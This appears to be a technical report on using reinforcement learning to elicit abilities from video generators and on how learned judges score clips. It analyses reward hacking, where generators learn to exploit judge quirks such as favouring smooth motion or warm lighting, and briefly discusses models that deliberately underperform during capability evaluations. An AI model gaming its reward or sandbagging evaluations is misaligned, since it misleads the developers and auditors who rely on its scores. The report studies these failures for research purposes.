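# Reinforcement learning as a way to elicit capabilities from generative models, and how generators game learned judges

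## Eliciting a capability, and who checks the result

A generative model learns from a large collection of text, images or video to produce more of the same kind. Developers often train it further, sometimes with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and something scores each attempt. An update to the model's weights then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This can bring out abilities that the model rarely shows when people ask for them, as well as other behavior that happens to score well.

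A video model can be given a picture of a maze, with a ball at the start, and asked for a clip in which the ball travels to the exit. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on tasks of this kind. The model has to read the layout, find a route and draw the ball's motion along it. The clip may look excellent and still show the ball sliding through a wall, so something has to check whether it solves the maze. In this report, the generator is the model that produces the clip, and the verifier is whatever decides whether the clip is right.

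### Showing an ability and having one

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines what it means to have an ability. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt works.

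For the maze, a prompt that listed every turn would serve the same purpose as the dictionary. This is a practical concern because some commercial video systems pass the user's request through a language model that rewrites it and could add the turns. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Veo models through an interface with such a rewriter, so they also gave the maze images to a language model on its own.

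Teaching, by contrast, adds an ability that the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one may produce identical scores before training, and that accuracy may rise with more training data in both cases. The difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to draw out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information.

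Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose separating elicitation from creation by a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviors it can practically produce under a finite budget of sampling, search and training. The budget matters because a language model assigns some probability to almost any string, so without a limit almost any output would count as accessible. Suppose that a generator has a 1 percent chance of producing a clip that solves a particular maze. A hundred independent attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Training that makes such clips the usual result is elicitation. If the odds were one in a billion, no realistic amount of sampling would find the clip, and a method that made it common would have to add something, such as new demonstrations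 or a search procedure that preserves promising partial solutions.

Researchers disagree about whether RL only elicits capabilities or also creates them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, describe the question as unsettled for mathematical reasoning in language models. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create capabilities, because training on sub-tasks that a model can already solve lets it assemble longer chains of reasoning that were absent before. Li and Liu reply, in effect, that the name of the training method cannot settle the question, because the same algorithm may reweight behavior already within the model's reach or, when combined with search or tools, extend that reach. This seems right, and it implies that anyone claiming elicitation should report how many attempts the original model had.

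Elicitation matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a test that elicits poorly understates what a model can do, and a developer may release the model on the strength of the low score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore aims for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. Otherwise, someone may find a better technique after release and show that the safeguards were too weak. The paper also acknowledges that elicitation can always be improved further, which leaves no clear stopping point. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a low score could also be deliberate. A laboratory might hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or the model itself might underperform during evaluation. Even without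 concealment, a score depends on the prompt as well as the model, and Wiedemer and colleagues treat their measurements as a lower bound on what video models can do.

### What each route needs

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights and needs only a good prompt, but nobody knows in advance which prompts will work. For a video model, the opening image is also part of the prompt. The same maze could be drawn as a black-and-white grid, a video game or a photorealistic floor plan, and the answer could be shown as a moving object or a glowing line. Wiedemer and colleagues settled on a maze prompt in which the red circle slides along the white path, never enters the black areas and stops on the green circle. The prompt also rules out camera movement and changes to the maze, because Veo tends to keep a scene moving.

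In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects demonstrations of the desired output and adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce them. A program can generate mazes and their solutions in bulk, but for an instruction such as "cut the carrots," someone must find or film successful examples across many kitchens, knives and carrots. Stapf, Acuaviva Huertos and colleagues (2026) note in *World Model Self-Distillation* that demonstrations cost more to collect when tasks are long or require fine handling of objects. Li and Liu object to the common dismissal of SFT as mere imitation, because the training objective does not specify where the examples come from. They might be human work, the output of a stronger model or the generator's own best attempts. SFT is limited by how well the examples cover the behavior the developer wants.

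RL needs only a way to score attempts, not a clever prompt or a demonstration. This makes it attractive where people can recognize a good result but can't produce one, including cases where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any available human demonstrator. One drawback is that at least some attempts must earn a useful score. If every clip fails equally, the scores don't indicate how to change the model, which is why Liu and colleagues begin RL from a model already trained with SFT on maze demonstrations. Another is that every attempt must be generated, which takes a lot of compute for video.

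### When checking is easier than producing

RL with a verifier assumes that, for many structured tasks, finding a valid solution is much harder than checking a proposed one. Stapf and colleagues call this the generation–verification asymmetry. For example, someone who guesses at twenty two-way junctions has about one chance in a million of getting every turn right, but checking a proposed route means looking at only twenty turns. If the assumption holds, the verifier doesn't need to be able to do the task, so a model that cannot produce video could still be used to train one that does.

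The maze example makes the premise look safer than it is, because a list of moves is easy to check but a generator produces pixels. A verifier must first recover the ball's path from the frames, and the ball may blur, split in two, or vanish behind a wall and reappear on the far side. The maze may also change during the clip, so that a route that is legal in the last frame was blocked in the first. A verifier can easily miss a violation that lasts a fraction of a second, though it counts as much as a long one. Many requests also have no agreed list of moves to recover. Whether a person has successfully opened a truck door, for example, depends on contact, force and timing, and *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable supervision for these is scarce and expensive.

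A verifier that is itself a neural network must trace the corridors accurately to check the route, which is a good part of what solving the maze requires. Smooth, purposeful motion is much easier to detect, and a verifier that relies on it will pass wrong routes that look purposeful, a problem that Liu and colleagues encountered. Whether checking is easier than solving therefore depends on the verifier as well as the task. For the same maze, it can be easier for a program that reads coordinates but not for a model that watches the clip.

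### Kinds of verifier

A rule-based checker is a program that tests an output against explicit rules or a known answer. Liu and colleagues place an object tracker on the ball in the first frame, follow its center through the clip and compare the resulting path with the optimal one. Their reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The exact-match term (weight 0.3) is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. The precision term (weight 0.5) is the share of the route completed before the first mistake. The fidelity term (weight 0.2) falls when the maze's background changes. A clip that follows a ten-step route correctly for six steps and then goes wrong, with a fidelity of 0.95, scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.49.

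Designers of explicit rules still have to choose what counts as correct. Wiedemer and colleagues also extract the path automatically, but they accept any route that reaches the goal without an illegal move, whereas the exact-match term above rejects a legal detour. Explicit rules are also not sharply separate from learned systems, since they may rely on an object tracker, which can make mistakes.

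Where no such program exists, developers turn to a learned judge, a trained model that scores outputs. One type is the reward model. People compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model $r_\phi$ learns to predict their choices, commonly through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer output $y_a$ to output $y_b$ is

$$P(y_a \succ y_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\phi(y_a)-r_\phi(y_b))}}.$$

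The score therefore measures predicted preference. It tracks correctness only as far as the people making the comparisons noticed errors and cared about them.

The other type needs no new preference data. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text, so a developer can show it the clip, ask whether the task is complete and convert the answer into a score. The same model can grade mazes, carrots and truck doors if the developer rewords the question. Stapf and colleagues use such a judge, but they describe its verdicts as noisy and treat them as a weak signal to combine with other guidance. Liu and colleagues use the maze benchmark from *Reasoning via Video* (2025), which includes both rule-based metrics and a VLM's rating of how well the clip obeys the rules.

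### Proxy reward and reward hacking

All of these verifiers substitute for a judgment that nobody can compute directly. Let $x$ be the input (the maze picture and the instruction) and $y$ the clip. The true reward $R(x,y)$ measures what the developer wants, and the proxy reward $\tilde R(x,y)$ is the score used in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when the proxy does not preserve the true reward's ordering of outputs, so that a worse clip can score at least as well as a better one.

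A misspecified reward does not by itself amount to reward hacking, which concerns what happens under training. Write $\pi$ for the generator's distribution over clips, and let

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)], \qquad \tilde J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\tilde R(x,y)]$$

be its average true and proxy rewards. On a definition that Wang and colleagues take from Skalse and colleagues, training that moves the generator from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ is reward hacking when

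$$\tilde J(\pi_1) > \tilde J(\pi_0) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_0).$$

It makes sense to count a stall in $J$ as well as a fall, since the developer sees the score rise without any improvement in $J$.

Suppose, for illustration, that a generator makes two kinds of clip. In one, the ball moves jerkily along the correct route, with true reward $R=1$ and proxy reward $\tilde R=0.6$. In the other, it glides down a wrong corridor, with $R=0$ and $\tilde R=0.9$. If the two are equally common at first, the average true reward is 0.5 and the average proxy reward is 0.75. Training favors the gliding clips because their proxy reward is higher. Once they make up nine in ten clips, the average proxy reward has risen to 0.87 and the average true reward has fallen to 0.1. The judge scores each kind of clip as it did before, but the generator now produces the overrated kind more often. A common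 precaution is a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving far from the original model's distribution.

### How noise becomes a video

Most current video generators turn random noise into a clip through a series of small steps. In the design that Li, Gu and colleagues describe as dominant, an encoder compresses each training video in space and time into a smaller array of numbers, its latent. Training then mixes the latent $x_0$ of a real clip with random noise $x_1$ in varying proportions, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, where $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). In flow matching, a neural network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the conditioning $c$, which for the maze consists of the instruction and the opening picture. It learns to predict the velocity, meaning the direction and rate of change along the line from clip to noise, by minimizing

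$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert (x_1-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right].$$

Diffusion models also learn to undo the corruption of real data, often by predicting the noise in a corrupted sample rather than a velocity.

To make a new clip, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and works back to $t=0$. At each step the network estimates the velocity and the sampler moves the latent a short distance in the opposite direction, $x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Delta t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$. Liu and colleagues use 50 steps when they evaluate their model. A decoder then converts the finished latent into frames. Because the latent covers the whole clip, the sampler generates the beginning and end of the ball's route together, whereas autoregressive video models generate a clip piece by piece. The basic flow-matching sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same noise, picture and instruction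 always produce the same clip.

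## How reinforcement learning changes an image or video generator

Each training step uses a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of clips, typically between 12 and 24, and the verifier scores each finished clip. The training program compares each score with the others in the group. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the denoising steps that produced the better clips become more probable and those that produced the worse clips become less probable. The next training step repeats this with new prompts and the updated generator.

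### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To make a clip more probable, the training program needs a measure of how probable it already is. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. A diffusion or flow-matching model gives no such number for a finished image or clip. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision with its own probability. Its method is called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

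At noise level $t$, the state consists of the conditioning $c$, the value of $t$ and the partly denoised latent $x_t$. The action is the next, slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-\Delta t}$. The policy, meaning the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is $p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)$. Every step earns a reward of zero except the last, when the verifier gives the finished output a score $r(x_0,c)$. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting gradient of the average reward as

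$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the change in weights that would make one denoising step more likely, multiplied by the whole output's final score. The formula uses only the value of the score, so the verifier can be a program, a neural network or a person.

Each of these decisions affects the whole clip, because the latent covers all the frames at once. The first decision slightly shifts the ball's whole route rather than choosing its first turn, and later decisions sharpen that route. Li and colleagues note that the latent's compression makes fine temporal detail less accessible and motion harder to control precisely.

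### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

DDPO was designed for diffusion samplers that add a little fresh noise at every step, so each step has a probability distribution over possible next latents. The basic flow-matching sampler instead computes $x_{t-\Delta t}$ exactly from $x_t$, which puts all the probability on a single point. Even a tiny change to the weights would move that point, and the latent produced before would then have probability zero. The training program would therefore have no usable way to measure that a step became, for example, 5 percent more likely. Deterministic sampling also gives the training program less variety to compare, because clips for the same prompt can differ only through their starting noise.

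In May 2025, two papers offered nearly the same solution. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, replaced the deterministic sampler, which follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), with a random one that follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE). With the time direction used earlier, the Flow-GRPO step is

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=\underbrace{x_t-\Delta t\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta\bigr)\right]}_{\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)}+\;\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

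where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise. If $\sigma_t$ is zero, this is the ordinary sampler. The extra term in the brackets has a simple meaning. Since $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$ and the velocity is $x_1-x_0$, the quantity $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise $x_1$. Each step therefore removes somewhat more of the estimated noise than the ordinary sampler would, and then adds fresh noise to make up for it. In the limit of small steps, the distribution of latents at each noise level stays the same as under the original sampler, so the change does not in itself alter what the generator tends to make.

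The transition is now a Gaussian whose center depends on the network:

$$\pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\bigl(x_{t-\Delta t};\;\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\;\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\,I\bigr).$$

Its density is easy to compute, and clips in a group can now take different paths from the same starting noise. Xue and colleagues give every clip in a group the same starting noise. When they used different starting noise for each clip, training on HunyuanVideo, an open video model, became unstable and led to reward hacking.

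The amount of noise needs tuning. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and varied $a$. At 0.1 the samples differed too little and the reward rose slowly, while 0.7 worked well and 1.0 was no better. Larger values degraded the images so much that they all scored zero and training failed. The added noise is mainly for training, and both papers evaluate the trained model with the deterministic sampler.

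### From scores to advantages

The gradient above multiplies each step by the raw score, which is a poor guide by itself. A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard maze and bad for an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for language models, compares each output only with others made from the same prompt. For a group of $G$ clips with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group-relative advantage of clip $i$ is

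$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2},$$

in the version given by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*. Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, not the sampler's noise level $\sigma_t$. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected score, and GRPO saves its cost by using the group's mean.

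Suppose a generator makes four clips of a maze and only the first shows a correct solution, so a rule-based checker gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful clip's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failed clip's is about −0.58.

Suppose a learned judge scores four clips of someone cutting carrots at 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. The clips are equally good, but the judge scores the first slightly higher because its lighting is warmer. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is about 0.00866. The first clip's advantage is 0.015 / 0.00866, which is again about 1.73, and the others again get about −0.58.

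| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Top clip's advantage | Each other clip's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.92, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.00866 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Training therefore pushes as hard toward warm lighting as toward solving the maze. If GRPO subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, the maze result would count fifty times as much as the lighting. Some programs divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which changes 1.73 to 1.5 in both groups, so the two still count equally. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this effect an "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking in image generators.

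The damage depends on why the scores differ. If the extra 0.02 is random noise in the judge's output, it will favor a different kind of clip in each group, and the resulting updates will largely cancel over many prompts. But if the judge consistently scores warm lighting a little higher, the updates toward warm lighting will accumulate. The problem is also likely to grow as training succeeds, because once nearly every clip is good, the judge's small quirks may account for most of the remaining differences in score.

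If every clip in a group gets the same score, each has an advantage of zero, so the model often learns nothing from pass/fail rewards on hard tasks, where every clip may fail. Very small groups are also unreliable, because the mean and standard deviation of a few scores are poor estimates. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called VideoRLVR and reports that groups of four or fewer gave erratic advantages, while gains tapered off beyond 16.

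Developers often use several judges at once. Xue and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each judge and then add the advantages, because the judges score on different scales. This prevents a judge that scores from 0 to 100 from outweighing one that scores from 0 to 1, but it also gives a judge whose scores barely vary within a group as much influence as one whose scores vary widely.

### Raising and lowering the probability of each step

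Sampling clips is expensive, so developers usually make several weight updates from one batch. After the first update, the clips come from a slightly outdated version of the generator, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The training program corrects for this with the likelihood ratio of each denoising step,

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(x^i_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^i_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^i_t,c)},\qquad
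\log\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\lVert x^i_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2-\lVert x^i_{t-\Delta t}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}.$$

The ratio exceeds 1 when the updated network's center is closer than the old one to the latent that the sampler drew. For example, a latent might have just one number and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. If the sampler landed 0.1 above the old center and an update moves the center up by 0.02, the distance shrinks to 0.08. The log-ratio is (0.01 − 0.0064) / 0.02 = 0.18, so the step has become about 1.2 times as likely. The program thus teaches the network to aim toward the random nudges that preceded a good score and away from those that preceded a bad one. A video latent contains many numbers, and summing the differences across all of them could make the ratio enormous, so Zhu and colleagues average them instead.

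For each denoising step of each clip, GRPO computes

$$\min\Bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Bigr)$$

and maximizes the average of this quantity over all the steps and clips, usually with a KL penalty subtracted. For a clip with a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a step's ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. For a negative advantage, it stops rewarding further decreases below $1-\varepsilon$. This limits how far one batch can move the generator. The limit can be very tight, and Xue and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001. It has no effect when each batch supports only one update, because the old and new networks are then identical and every ratio is 1, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out.

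Even with clipping, the objective applies the same advantage $A_i$ to every denoising step of a clip, although one step may have determined the ball's route and another only the grain of the walls. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes several ways to assign credit more precisely. BranchGRPO lets clips share their early denoising steps and then split, so any difference in score must come from the steps after the split. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step, so differences in score can be attributed to that step. Both methods help identify which steps affected the score, but they don't correct errors in the score itself.

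### Training on the judge's gradients

Some methods skip the sampling of alternatives and use the judge's internal calculations. If the judge is a neural network $r_\phi$, its score is a differentiable function of the pixels. The program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the score, and then pass that information back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights:

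$$\nabla_\theta\, r_\phi(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0} r_\phi(x_0,c).$$

ReFL and DRaFT train image generators by passing the gradient of a judge's score back through the denoising process, and VADER does the same for video. They differ in how much of that process the gradient passes through. ReFL stops partway through denoising, estimates the finished image from the current latent, and differentiates the judge's score of that estimate. One version of DRaFT completes the image but passes the gradient back through only the last few steps.

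RL gets much less information from a judge than gradient-based training can. Zhu and colleagues train on clips of 81 frames at 480 × 832 pixels, or about 97 million color values. RL receives one number for each clip, while a judge that examined every frame could provide a gradient with 97 million entries. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) find that gradient-based estimates vary less from sample to sample, but that methods relying on a guess at the finished image are badly biased when the latent is still mostly noise. Score-based estimates avoid that bias but become noisier toward the end of denoising.

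Gradients also have a drawback when the judge is imperfect. They give the direction in pixel space that raises the score fastest, whether or not a person would see any improvement. RL can exploit a flaw in the judge only after the generator happens to produce a clip that benefits from it. This probably makes RL slower to find such flaws, but the carrot example suggests that it can still find them.

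For the maze, direct backpropagation is usually not an option, because a program that tracks the ball and counts illegal moves has no useful gradient, and neither does a commercial model that returns only a written verdict. Backpropagation also requires enough memory to keep the intermediate results of both the judge and the generator, which Xue and colleagues identify as a particular problem for video. Where both approaches are possible, the gap in scores can be small. With Stable Diffusion, an image generator, Xue and colleagues raised the average score on HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences, from 0.239 to 0.365 using DanceGRPO and to 0.357 using ReFL. The same judge supplied the training signal, so these figures measure how well each method raises the score but are weak evidence of image quality.

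### From DDPO to velocity matching

DDPO showed that RL could train an image generator, but it did not scale well. Xue and colleagues report that it became unstable with more than about a hundred prompts, and that it always diverged when they applied it to flow-matching models with added noise. In 2025 they wrote that production systems relied mostly on ReFL and on direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO made RL a practical alternative, and Liu, He and Li count more than 200 later papers in this line of work. VideoRLVR, from 2026, still uses the Flow-GRPO recipe.

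A newer family of methods does without step probabilities altogether. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, generate a clip $x_0$ with any sampler, score it, and mix it with fresh noise $x_1$ to make a new training example $x_t$. They then apply the ordinary flow-matching loss, weighted by a reward $w_i$ that can be negative:

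$$w_i\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2.$$

The network becomes more likely to produce that clip if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. An optional second term keeps the predicted velocity close to that of a reference model. Because the loss uses only the finished clip, the generator can use its fast deterministic sampler, and the program doesn't have to store the intermediate latents. Choi and colleagues show that two other recent methods, DiffusionNFT and Reinforce Adjoint Matching, amount to versions of the same update.

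Choi and colleagues estimate that their method takes 5.8 GPU-hours for an iteration of 256 videos on a small version of the Wan video model, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO and 14.5 for DanceGRPO. Their method also scored 84.1 on VBench, a video-quality benchmark, against 79.5 for DanceGRPO. The quality comparison is weaker evidence than the compute comparison, because the DanceGRPO score comes from another paper with its own training set-up, and Choi and colleagues added a reward for motion that had a large effect on their result. As of late 2026, velocity-based methods appear to need less compute for video, while GRPO with added noise is still common. Switching to the newer methods does not remove the problem with small score differences. Advantage Weighted Matching, another method in the newer family, still weights each clip by its group-relative advantage.

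### What a training step costs

Most of the compute is needed because a clip must be finished before it can be scored. For HunyuanVideo, Xue and colleagues list 32 prompts per iteration, 12 samples per prompt and 25 denoising steps per sample, which makes 9,600 denoising steps before the first weight update. Each step runs a large network over the latent of a whole clip. They used 64 H800 GPUs for text-to-video training, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion.

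Using rougher samples can speed up training. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues cut the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training and kept 40 for evaluation. Training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward. The ten-step images had visible color shifts and blurred details, but all the images in a group shared these defects, so the ranking within the group remained useful. Going down to five steps gave no consistent further gain. Whether this method works depends on the verifier, since a judge of fine texture, or a tracker that loses a blurred ball, might rank rough samples badly.

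Another way is to update only some of the steps. Xue and colleagues train on a random 60 percent. They also tried training on only the first 30 percent, where the latent is noisiest, and found that these steps contributed more than their share but were not enough by themselves.

Zhu and colleagues take this further with a method they call Early-Step Focus. Their generator takes 20 denoising steps to make each training clip, but they add noise and compute gradients only in the first 10. The other 10 run deterministically and fill in the details. On mazes, this cut the time per training step by about 40 percent, from 156 to 93.5 seconds, while the success rate went from 72.3 to 72.2 percent. The early steps largely settle a clip's layout, including the ball's route, and the maze verifier checks little else. A reward for sharp textures or natural skin would depend more on the later steps, so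 the same shortcut could hurt results more.

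## How a vision-language model grades a generated video

When the verifier is a vision-language model, software samples frames from the clip and a vision encoder turns them into vectors. A language model processes those vectors together with a written prompt, and a read-out converts the result into a score. This process loses some information, and the generator loses no reward for mistakes that don't affect the score.

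### From frames to a score

A judge usually sees only a small share of a clip's frames. VideoReward, a judge introduced in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), samples two frames per second at about 448 × 448 pixels. A typical clip from the Wan video model has 81 frames at 16 frames per second, so VideoReward would see every eighth frame. If the maze ball spends three frames inside a wall, the sample has a three-in-eight chance of including one of them.

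More frames and higher resolution generally made VideoReward more accurate. Sampling frames at a constant interval also worked better for judging motion than taking a constant number of frames, probably because a constant number makes the same movement look more abrupt in a longer clip. *TeleBoost* (2026), which describes a training system for video generators, warns that judges are sensitive to frame rate, resolution and sampling method. Two laboratories that choose different settings could therefore use the same judge and reward different clips.

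The vision encoder turns each sampled frame into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The prompt contains the grading criteria and the request the generator was meant to fulfil. The language model processes the frames and prompt as one sequence, producing a vector at every position and, at the end, a probability for each possible next token.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, describe three common ways to get a score from these outputs:

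- **A scalar head** is a small trained network that converts the vector at the last position into one number. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces the word-predicting layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, with such a head, although it scores answers about videos rather than generated clips.
- **Special tokens** are markers that the developer adds to the input, one for each quality to be scored. A trained layer converts the vector at each marker into a separate score.
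- **The probability of "yes"** needs no new layer. The developer asks whether the clip meets a requirement and reads how likely the model is to answer "yes". *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a VLM sampled frames and a list of yes/no questions, and rewards the log-probability of the desired answers.

The position of a special token matters because the score read from it can depend only on what comes before it. VideoReward places the tokens for visual quality and motion before the user's request, so those scores depend only on the video, and places the token for text match after the request. When a judge reads every score from the last position, the visual-quality score for the same video can change with the request.

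### The log-odds reward

A developer who asks a yes/no question can use the log-odds as the reward:

$$r=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})=z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}},$$

where $z$ is the raw score, or logit, that the model gives each word before converting its scores into probabilities. Any probability that goes to other words cancels out. A judge that gives "yes" 0.45 and "no" 0.05, with the rest spread over other words, has the same log-odds as one that gives them 0.90 and 0.10, namely log 9, or about 2.20.

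Log-odds also keep clips apart when the judge is nearly certain about all of them. Suppose that a judge gives three clips of the same maze "yes" probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, with the remainder on "no". The group-relative advantages depend on which version of the score the training program uses:

| p(yes) | Log-odds | Advantage from p(yes) | Advantage from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.21 |
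| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

Training with probabilities encourages the second clip about half as strongly as the third, while training with log-odds has almost no effect on the second clip and concentrates on the third. *SHIFT* (2026) reports a more severe version of this problem with a different kind of judge, a binary classifier. Its probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that they barely differed between clips, and training stalled. *SHIFT* subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, so these small differences stayed small. It solved the problem by using the raw logits and capping the resulting advantages.

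The drawback is that log-odds give great weight to differences in confidence. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the reward slightly more than moving from 0.50 to 0.90, even if the extra confidence comes from warmer lighting. Log-odds are therefore a good reward only if the judge's confidence tracks correctness.

Probabilities appear to carry information that a written grade loses. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs recordings of robots with a prompt that states that the video shows a robot completing a given task and asks whether this is true. The score is the log-probability of "True". They scored successively longer portions of 497 successful recordings and checked whether the scores rose as the portions got longer. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.32 for an earlier method that asks the same model to write progress percentages. Chen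 and colleagues acknowledge that a score that simply rose with time would also do well on this measure, so they separately tested whether the score responded to the instruction. Wrapping the prompt in the model's usual chat format could substantially reduce performance.

Written verdicts can also accept too many failed attempts. *VLAW* (2026) found this with the plain yes/no answers of a small Qwen model it fine-tuned to judge robot attempts from 16 frames. Accepting an attempt only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. If the remaining probability is all on "no", this means requiring log-odds above 1.39.

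### Judges trained on human preferences

VideoReward, which some papers call VideoAlign after the project it belongs to, learns to score videos from people's comparisons of them. Liu and colleagues gave 16,000 prompts to 12 video generators and arranged the 108,000 videos into 182,000 pairs with the same prompt. Annotators judged each pair separately on three qualities, choosing the better video or declaring a tie. Visual quality covers what a still frame can show, such as sharpness and plausible anatomy. Motion quality covers stability, natural movement and whether there is enough movement. Text alignment covers how well the subject, action, setting and camera work match the prompt.

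The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5. Training on pairs consistently gave better accuracy than training on these ratings, because people can often prefer one of two videos even when they would rate both 4.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties. VideoReward uses an extension with a parameter $\theta>1$, in which

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}},$$

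and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Liu and colleagues set $\theta$ to 5. Two videos with equal scores then have a two-thirds chance of a tie and a one-sixth chance of a win each way. If A scores 2 points higher, its chance of winning rises to about 60 percent. Without ties, the judge often gave clearly different scores to videos that people considered equal. With them, those differences clustered near zero. This helps with the small, meaningless gaps that group-relative advantages magnify, but it doesn't remove them.

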